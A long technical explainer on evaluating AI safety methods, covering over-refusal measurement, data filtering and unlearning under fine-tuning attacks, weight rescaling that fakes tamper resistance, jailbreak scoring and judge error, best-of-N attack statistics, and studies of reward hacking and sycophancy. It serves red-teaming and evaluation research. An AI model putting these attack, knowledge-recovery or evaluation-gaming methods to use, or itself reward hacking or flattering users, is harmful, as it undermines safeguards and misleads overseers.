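For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they used a strong filter that removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the unfiltered one shows what the filtered ones would have learned without filtering.

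Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and three other language models could answer 405 of its questions from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed those 405 questions first. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one scored 34.7%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. But when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering brought the score down to chance.

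The filter might also have removed the multiple-choice questions that help a model learn the format. To check this, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents of harmless multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Some runs changed all the weights, and others changed only a small added set. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

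#### When the prompt contains the answer

A model trained on filtered data lacks certain facts but can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, even those also trained on filtered data, because circuit breaking interferes with the use of the material. No model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

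O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without the model. But the model may still help by explaining the document or combining it with others, so an evaluation of a model with a search tool should test whether it gives this help.

#### Facts and willingness

Filtering seems much less effective when the target is a kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another project, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. A team that filters toxic text should test jailbreak resistance separately, since filtering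 may reduce it.

### Choosing the training budget, data and learning rate

"Resists fine-tuning" has meant resisting very different amounts of training. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier papers and found that the longest attack in each ranged from 8 steps to 3,000. They acknowledge that even 10,000 steps isn't much, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little cost. An evaluator should plot accuracy against the amount of training and continue until the protected model's accuracy matches the unprotected model's or the stated budget runs out.

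Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP questions and training text cost more than $200,000, and data on truly dangerous methods would require rarer expertise. The threat model should therefore specify what text the attacker has. A sensible order is to train the model first on harmless text of the kind a customer would use, then on text from a neighbouring field, and finally on text about the protected topic. For the last test, the evaluator should use a safe stand-in for that text and score the model on questions that were not in it.

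The *learning rate*, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can determine the result by itself. If it is too low, the model barely changes within the training budget, and if it is too high, training breaks the model, so either mistake can look like resistance. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

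In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For each model, they chose the learning rate that let it catch up with an unfiltered model in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up as one treated with RMU. Filtering out individual medical tokens instead raised this to 13 times. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a model's initial performance was a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needed to catch up.

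Document filtering has a far smaller advantage here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate for all the models in their main attack. The difference in tuning may partly explain this, but the two teams also compared filtering against different defences and measured recovery differently.

Rathi and Radford's best-known number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token filtering, which means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one's medical ability with about 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute. The slowdown measures how little the filtered model knows before any attack. It is easy to mistake for a measure of resistance, which would have to show how long an attacker needs to teach the model what was filtered out.

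### Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge

Suppose an unlearned model recovers the removed knowledge after 200 training steps. To interpret this number, the evaluator needs to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model needs 2,000 steps, the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge before the training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a model trained on filtered data as its "gold standard" for this reason.

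The two models should also be about equally capable, since a weaker model may learn everything more slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model. To test its resistance fairly, the researchers compared the resulting model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched its own. *DETER* (2026) describes a method for suppressing knowledge during pretraining, and measures how much fine-tuning, at a tuned learning rate, the model needs to match an unfiltered one.

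Even a good comparison of recovery times can mislead. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that different weights can give exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. For example, a model that computes $abx$ from input $x$ and weights $a$ and $b$ gives the same outputs with $a=b=1$ as with $a=8,\ b=\tfrac18$. To a first approximation, one small training step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 64 in the second, so the second model starts learning about 32 times as fast.

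They applied the same idea to the *Deep Ignorance* models, rescaling pairs of weights without changing the outputs. The table shows accuracy after 293 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
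| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an evaluator accounts for rescaling, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. On held-out questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with only three runs that gap could be chance. Also, only the filtered model received the speed-up, and 293 steps is a small part of the original 10,000-step attack. The last row is more worrying for evaluators because it shows that a developer could make a model appear resistant without removing any knowledge.

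In another of their experiments, a small classifier that had gone through unlearning took 252 steps on average to recover. A version that had never learned the task took 75, so by recovery time alone, the unlearned model looked less capable of the task than one that had never learned it. In one run, rescaling cut the unlearned model's recovery from 280 steps to 25. Slow recovery may therefore mean only that the weights are hard to train from their current values.

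Fast recovery doesn't prove that knowledge was hidden, either. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model with output $aX$, where $X$ is $-1$ or $+1$ and the correct answer is $X$. At $a=0$ the output is always zero, but a single training step can set $a$ to 1 and make every answer correct. One example is enough to learn this rule but not a list of unrelated facts, so Deeb and Roger's split is better evidence about whether information remains.

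Recovery time is still the right measure of how much effort an attack would take. To measure it, the evaluator should let the attacker search over learning rates, training methods and rescalings for every model in the comparison, then report the fastest recovery found for each model.

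## Scoring the attacks and sizing the test

The tests of unlearning and filtering used multiple-choice questions, so attacks could be scored with an answer key. A jailbreak usually produces free text, so someone has to decide what counts as success, and that decision can change the result more than the safety method does.

### What counts as a success

An evaluator can count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse, if the answer contains harmful material, or if the answer would help someone carry out the request. If the model agrees to explain a crime and then writes nonsense, the attack meets only the lowest of these standards.

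In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much an attack's measured success can depend on the scoring standard. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Under keyword matching, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, it worked in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) and ranked first. When a language model scored how useful the answers were, it worked in 4 cases (2.7%) and ranked last. The team reviewed 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

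The usefulness score follows StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the original request and the answer, then gives three marks. The mark $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while $s$ (how specific the answer is) and $c$ (how convincing it is) run from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\times\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

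An answer with $s=4$ and $c=3$ scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that agrees to help but gets the lowest mark for both qualities. Studies often count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack.

To check the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Keyword matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks (a correlation of −0.39), while StrongREJECT's ranking was close to it (0.85).

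StrongREJECT combines willingness and ability in one number, which can mislead an evaluator who is studying a side effect. If a safety method makes a model less competent, the model's score falls even if it refuses no more often. The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the score and run capability tests.

The right standard for a successful attack also depends on the harm. Scoring responses by their usefulness suits requests for dangerous instructions, but not requests for threatening messages, which do harm just by being written. For prompt injection, a program can often check directly whether the model took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

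### When a judge treats two models differently

A judge's mistakes would matter less if they affected both models equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why they may not. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

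$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured attack success rates are still 46% and 60% if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% for the first model but 90% and 30% for the second. A developer who compared these models would see a 14-point difference in security that doesn't exist.

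A safety method could cause such an error by changing how a model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers almost always agreed with the original labels, but some automated judges did not. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

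| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Each of the 50 harmful answers equals two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little, but the rise for HarmBench is 12 answers. If training made a model's prose more like a story, this judge's scores could show a large fall in successful attacks when none had occurred. Added text can have an even stronger effect. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful answer after Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless answer to each. A model that learns to add paragraphs of safety advice after its answers might cause a milder version of the same error.

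*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, with human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper's text mistakenly gives 78% for this group). On a balanced sample of the labelled answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain harmful requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

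The title overstates how bad judges are in general. The researchers labelled only flagged answers, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. Some attacks also generated thousands of answers per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. But an attack success rate counts only flagged answers, so the result is still a serious problem for anyone who reports one without checking it.

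The paper's remedy is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest rate before this correction had the lowest rate after it. Precision doesn't account for successes that the judge missed, though, and a change in style can increase those. To compare two models, the evaluator should have people label both flagged and unflagged answers:

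1. Draw a random sample of each from the base model, the trained model and the benign control.
2. Remove the model names and the judge's verdicts, then shuffle the answers together.
3. Give at least two people the original request, the answer and a written definition of success.
4. For each model, calculate $Fa+(1-F)b$, where $F$ is the share of all answers that the judge flagged, $a$ is the share of flagged answers that people confirm, and $b$ is the share of unflagged answers that people consider successes.

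Suppose the judge flags 30% of the base model's answers as successful attacks and 15% of the trained model's. Human reviewers confirm 70% of the flagged answers for both models. They also find that 5% of the base model's unflagged answers and 15% of the trained model's were successes. The corrected success rates are 24.5% and 23.3%, so nearly all of the apparent halving was judge error. The sample of unflagged answers should be large, because $b$, the success rate among them, applies to most of the data.

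Blinding is imperfect when the models write differently, since labellers may notice two styles. They can still label fairly if they don't know which model writes in which style or what result the team hopes for.

### Why one answer per prompt is too few

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 requests and had 20 open models answer each of the 10,329 prompts ten times. Most prompts showed no variation in score, but for about a quarter the scores ranged over at least three quarters of the scale, and for nearly one in five, the figure cited earlier, they ranged from the bottom to the top. One answer is therefore enough for many prompts but badly misleading for others, and the evaluator can't tell which without sampling again.

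Angell and colleagues summarise the ten scores by their mean and their maximum. Both are worth reporting, because the mean describes an attacker who tries once and the maximum describes one who keeps trying.

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
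|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

A method that lowers an attack's success rate from 10% to 2% makes a large difference against someone who tries ten times by hand, but little against someone with a script that tries a hundred times.

The formula assumes that every request has the same $p$ and that attempts are independent. Real requests differ, and putting their average into the formula gives too high a figure for more than one attempt. Suppose one request in five has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the others have none. The average is 2%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts per request will succeed on 87% of requests, but they will succeed on only about 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for these differences by treating the probability as unknown and giving it a Beta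 distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If an attacker learns from failures, the formula gives too low a figure, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

It is safer to measure success at several values of $k$ than to extrapolate from one attempt. If an evaluator samples $n$ answers to a fixed prompt and $c$ of them are successes, the chance that a random $k$ of those answers include a success is

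$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 20 answers, the estimate for ten attempts is 50%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all requests.

Testing each request only once can miss successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B, an old and fairly cautious model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded on the first try under any of the scoring methods. When they sent each request 100 times, the usefulness judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and keyword matching found one for all of them. A manual reading, which the team calls informal, put the figure at about 42%.

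Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, it will flag about 63% of requests at least once in 100 tries, even if no attack works. A person should therefore check the flagged answers before anyone reports a success rate over many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

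### Success rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

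They also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a very high *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although the two studies used different judges. An evaluator who gives an attack $k$ tries should therefore also try the unmodified request $k$ times.

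Temperature also matters when comparing safety methods. In another of their experiments, raising the temperature hardly changed the average success per attempt except at the highest settings, but it steadily increased the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. A safety method that makes a model's answers more varied could have the same effect, and a test with one answer per prompt would miss it.

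Even the requests may not be comparable. The "harmful" requests in the earlier jailbreak study included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the study's ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A team that wants to say its model resists attack better than a published one should run both models through the same test instead of copying a number from the other paper.

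### How many requests to use

StrongREJECT contains 313 requests. Souly and colleagues calculate that this is enough to estimate a success rate to within 4.6 percentage points with 90% confidence in the worst case. The margin for a difference between two separate tests of this size is about 6.5 points, so an improvement of five points could easily be due to chance.

These calculations treat the requests as unrelated. But 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular older set, ask for bomb-making instructions, and those 24 provide little more information than one. Similarly, collecting ten answers to each of 100 requests measures those 100 requests more precisely, but it isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 different requests.

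A result of zero also needs an interval. For $x$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat p=x/n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the *Wilson interval* is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

When $x=0$, the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 0 successes in 98 trials, this is $3.84/101.84$, or 3.8%. The $3/n$ rule gives 3.1%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A team that saw no successes in 98 trials can't rule out a true rate of 3.8%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

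### Comparing models on the same requests

Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If the evaluator gives both models the same requests, this variation largely cancels out, and a smaller test can detect the same difference.

Suppose attacks succeed on 60 of 200 requests before training and 44 after. If the two tests used different requests, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −1 to 17 percentage points, which includes zero. If they used the same 200 requests, the evaluator can count those where the results differ, perhaps 22 where the attack succeeded only before training and 6 where it succeeded only after. *McNemar's test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of these 28 requests were equally likely to fall on either side. Here it is about 0.4%, and the interval for the reduction narrows to between 3 and 13 points. With several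 answers per request, the evaluator can calculate the difference in success rates for each request and analyse those differences. Adaptive attacks can be paired only by request, because each model needs its own search.

#### Repeated training runs

The team also needs to repeat the training to claim that the *method* makes models harder to attack, because results can vary between runs as widely as they did in the backdoor experiments with Amulet.

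Suppose three training runs of a method give attack success rates of 18%, 24% and 30%, and three runs of the benign control give 28%, 31% and 34%. The averages differ by seven points, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. Testing each model on thousands more requests would barely reduce the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. A team that can do only one run should limit its claim to that model, not the method.

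#### Equal attacker budgets

Nguyen and colleagues compared a science-fiction jailbreak with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, one of their three models, the jailbreak had a 32% success rate with one answer, and the rewriting attack had a 64% success rate with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rates were 66% and 16%. The number of answers allowed may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one. Still, the reversal shows that changing the attack settings can easily affect success rates more than a safety method does.

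Both models should therefore face the same limits on queries, answer length, search settings, human hours and time spent tuning the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that even for a single attack with adjustable settings, researchers should report how the success rate varies across those settings. The final judge should differ from any judge that guided the search, since the search may have found attacks that exploit that judge's mistakes.

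Equal budgets can still be too small. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. Testing at several query limits can address both questions. If the two models differ at low limits but not at high ones, the method delays attackers but doesn't stop them.

#### Correcting for many tests

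Each combination of attack family, number of attempts and judge adds another test, so the evaluator should choose one judge and one number of attempts in advance. The remaining tests need a correction for multiple comparisons.

The *Holm correction* gives the same protection as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. With five attack families and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, the first two pass, because 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.012 is below 0.0125. The third fails, because 0.03 is above 0.0167. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni, and the first four would pass with no correction. The evaluator should give the change in percentage points next to each p-value, not a relative change like CrossRiskEval's.

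## Finding out what caused a gain

If attack success falls across repeated training runs and the result remains significant after correcting for multiple tests, the fall is probably not due to chance. It may still have little to do with what the method's designers intended. For example, a model will resist every jailbreak if it refuses all requests or can no longer write coherently. The evaluator needs to know the cause because it determines which attackers the gain will stop, what ordinary users lose, and how easily later training could undo it.

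The table lists six explanations with a control for each. Several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model refuses more of everything | Harmless requests that look harmful, and harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks |
| The model has lost ability | Capability tests, and a reading of the answers from failed attacks |
| Any fine-tuning would have had this effect | The matched benign control |
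| The model has become more capable in general | An equally capable model trained without the method |
| The attack prompts no longer fit the model | A new search, or new wording, for each model |
| The intended mechanism works | Removing, weakening or reversing that mechanism |

### More refusals of everything

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 harmful counterparts with as few changes as possible, such as how to kill a person. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both.

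The tested models are long out of date, but the results show why an evaluator needs both halves of the test. The table gives the share of questions each model fully refused.

| Model | Harmless questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |

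The safety prompt raised Mistral's refusal rate by 64 percentage points on harmful questions and about 9 points on harmless ones, so most of the change was a response to real harm. Llama 2's system prompt raised the refusal rate by 24 points on harmless questions and only 2 points on harmful ones.

Counting refusals also requires a careful judge. Keyword matching counted one answer as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. It also found refusals in only 7.5% of the plain Mistral model's answers to harmful questions, while people found full or partial refusals in 36%.

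Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal a model's weaknesses, but that passing it doesn't prove a strength. Newer models soon passed it. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly, and they built a larger test automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as several harmless ones. Three other models then voted to remove any that still looked harmful. The test has 80,000 of these rewritten prompts, including about 1,000 harder ones that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

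Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because they had caused refusals, so a model's score on them doesn't show how often it refuses in ordinary use. The score is better suited to comparing the base model, the trained model and the benign control. Small differences may also reflect mistakes in the test, since the team estimates that nearly 2% of the prompts could actually be harmful.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). Many published jailbreak defences also raised over-refusal considerably. The 32 models are now old, and a correlation between models can't explain a change in one of them, but these findings are still a good reason to check over-refusal before other explanations.

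Neither test puts its harmless requests inside jailbreaks. XSTest uses single-sentence questions, and Cui and colleagues told the model that wrote their requests to avoid fictional framing. The evaluator should therefore also put ordinary requests into the attack templates, as Wallace and colleagues did when they wrapped innocent questions in jailbreak-like text. If the trained model refuses to give a bread recipe during a role-play, it is probably reacting to the role-play.

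### Lost ability

StrongREJECT scores can't distinguish refusal from lost ability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured knowledge, instruction following and fluency when comparing jailbreak defences on four open models. It tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and instruction following with IFEval. A language model rated how fluent the answers were.

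Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, reduced fluency to nearly zero on three of the four models. The team measured fluency on harmful requests, where the method is meant to cause disruption, so the drop may not reflect a broader loss of ability. Testing fluency on harmless requests would show whether the damage spread further.

General exams can miss a narrow loss of ability, so if the attacks are requests for dangerous chemistry, the capability tests should include harmless chemistry at a similar level. The evaluator should also read a sample of the answers from failed attacks and sort them into refusals, incoherent answers, and willing but useless answers. If attacks fail more often but refusals are no more common, the model has probably lost ability, or perhaps no longer understands the disguised requests.

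### Comparing models at equal helpfulness

Many methods can block more attacks if the developer accepts a less helpful model. If each method is tested at only one setting, one may block more attacks simply because its developer gave up more helpfulness.

Assogba and colleagues dealt with this by varying the settings. Their defence changes a model's activations while it runs, and it has two settings: how many internal features to change and how strongly to change them. For each tolerated loss $v$, the team looked for the safest setting that kept every utility score within that limit:

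$$\phi^*(v)=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \text{Safety}(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_j(\text{base})-U_j(\phi)\le v\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\phi$ is a setting and $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are the scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. Repeating this for limits from 0.05 to 1 gives a curve for each adjustable defence. Setting a limit on each score, not just on the average, prevents a collapse in one from hiding behind the other two. The evaluator should choose the settings on one set of requests and report results on another.

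A method that works by training usually has no setting that adjusts its strength, but the evaluator can train versions with different amounts of its data. To test whether the model simply refuses more, the evaluator can also give the base model increasingly cautious system prompts, which makes a comparison curve that is easy to produce. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
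|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 4% |
| Base model, mildly cautious prompt | 48% | 9% |
| Base model, very cautious prompt | 35% | 18% |
| Trained model | 35% | 6% |

The trained model resists as many attacks as a model given the very cautious prompt but refuses only a third as many harmless requests, so general caution is unlikely to explain the gain. If it had refused 18% of harmless requests, the team could have gotten the same result by adding a few sentences to the system prompt.

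### Any fine-tuning at all

The fall from 60% to 35% is 25 percentage points. Suppose attacks succeed on 50% of requests against the benign control, which went through the same amount of training on harmless data. Then

$$\underbrace{60-35}_{25}=\underbrace{(60-50)}_{10}+\underbrace{(50-35)}_{15}.$$

Harmless training reproduces 10 of the 25 points, leaving 15 that the method could account for. With 400 different requests per model, the 95% margin of error on those 15 points is about 7 points, not counting differences between training runs.

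The 15 points measure what changed when the team trained on the method's data instead of harmless data. The team can't yet attribute them to the intended mechanism, because the method's data may also have made the model more cautious or less able. The remaining 10 points are harder to interpret, because they are the share of the gain due to fine-tuning only if the two effects add together, which this experiment can't check.

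A benign control can also do worse than the base model, because training on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals. If attacks succeed on 60% of requests before training, 60% after the method and 72% in the control, the method may have prevented a 12-point rise in attack success. A comparison with the base model alone would miss this effect.

The choice of harmless data for the control also matters. Training on mathematics alone changed several of CrossRiskEval's scores, and other data might have changed them differently. If the method trains on long, polite answers that the model wrote itself, the control should too. The strictest control keeps the method's whole procedure except the step that is supposed to produce the effect.

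### Greater general capability

Some training makes a model better at many things, including recognising a harmful request in disguise. A security gain could then be a by-product of general progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied this problem across safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. If $B$ is the resulting table, with a row for each model, the capability score of model $i$ is

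$$c_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i,$$

where $PC_1$ is the first principal component, the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. The team then checked how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks then used to measure "alignment", had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore improve these alignment scores by training a larger model, and present this as safety progress. Both benchmarks mostly measure how much people like an assistant's answers, which makes the result less surprising. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as a low correlation, but point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

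These models are now outdated, and later evidence suggests that jailbreak resistance doesn't simply increase with capability. In most areas of *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, Grok 4.5 was no harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.3, and extra reasoning gave GPT-5.6-Terra little if any protection against prompt injection. More capable models may even score worse on some attacks, because they can decode a disguised request and answer it more usefully.

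A correlation across many models can't show what one method did to one model. To find that out, the evaluator needs to compare that model with the same base model trained to a similar level on something unrelated to safety, such as programming problems. If the comparison model resists attacks just as well, the method offers no special protection.

### Attack prompts that no longer fit

Prompts found by searching on the base model tend to work best on that model, so a fair comparison needs a new search on each model, all with the same budget. In the example, suppose new searches succeed on 80% of requests against the benign control and 78% against the trained model. The 15-point advantage shrinks to 2 points, so it mostly applied to the old prompts. A check that takes less compute is to reword the static jailbreaks while keeping the same techniques.

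The evaluator can also search for prompts on the base model and the trained model separately, then test each set on both models. Suppose each set succeeds on 60% of requests on the model where it was found and 35% on the other. The two models then have different weaknesses, but neither is harder to attack.

### Testing the intended mechanism

Even if a gain remains after all this, the designers' explanation may be wrong. Anti-flattery training might reduce jailbreaks because it made the model less inclined to please users, or because the training examples happened to contain many firm, well-reasoned objections.

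An *ablation* removes one part of the method. The team could remove every training example in which the user insists on a wrong answer, add harmless examples to keep the amount of training the same, and train again. If the jailbreak gain remains, those examples weren't necessary for it.

The team can also vary the method's strength, for example by using the method's data for 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training examples and harmless data for the rest. The 0% version is the benign control. If attack success fell steadily from 50% to 35% as the method's share of the data grew, the fall would be hard to attribute to chance. But over-refusal could rise just as steadily, so the evaluator also has to check for it and other rival explanations at each strength.

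The most direct test is to change the proposed mechanism without retraining the model. Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user. If this direction explains the gain, shifting the trained model's activations toward agreement should make social-pressure jailbreaks work again, and shifting the base model's activations away from agreement should make them fail. The researchers should also shift both models' activations by the same amount in a random direction, because any large disturbance can change what a model refuses. Meng and colleagues used this kind of control when they reset randomly chosen neurons and saw almost no effect.

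Such tests don't always need access to a model's activations. When Wu and colleagues labeled outside data as the user's text, resistance to prompt injection fell, which suggests the labels had been helping.

### An example: consistency training on models that misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used several of these controls at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied bad behaviour and not mainly attacks, but they faced the same problem of finding out which part of a training method caused a change. Their experiment had three stages:

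1. Fine-tune an open model until it misbehaves in one particular way.
2. Have that model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to choose, filter or rewrite the answers.
3. Fine-tune the model on the results, then measure the bad behaviour again.

Two other methods skip the second stage and directly train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it.

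The team induced four kinds of misbehaviour in models. *Reward hacking* means gaming the way a task is scored. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice. Models showing *sycophancy* agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Models relying on a *spurious correlation* judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance.

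Across seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Spurious correlations fell in half the runs, as expected by chance, and sycophancy fell in only 25%. Africa and Mani think their sycophancy result differs from earlier, more favourable findings because their models were already sycophantic. When a sycophantic model writes its own training answers, those answers are sycophantic too.

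#### Training without selection

Several of the methods generate a number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is a bad one. If the method chooses among $k$ independent answers, the chance that the chosen answer is bad is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta\left(\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right)\right],$$

where $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are their scores. If bad answers tend to score higher, selection makes the problem worse, and a larger $k$ makes it worse still. If $\eta$ is flat, selection does nothing. In most of the team's measurements, $\eta$ varied by less than ten percentage points from the lowest scores to the highest.

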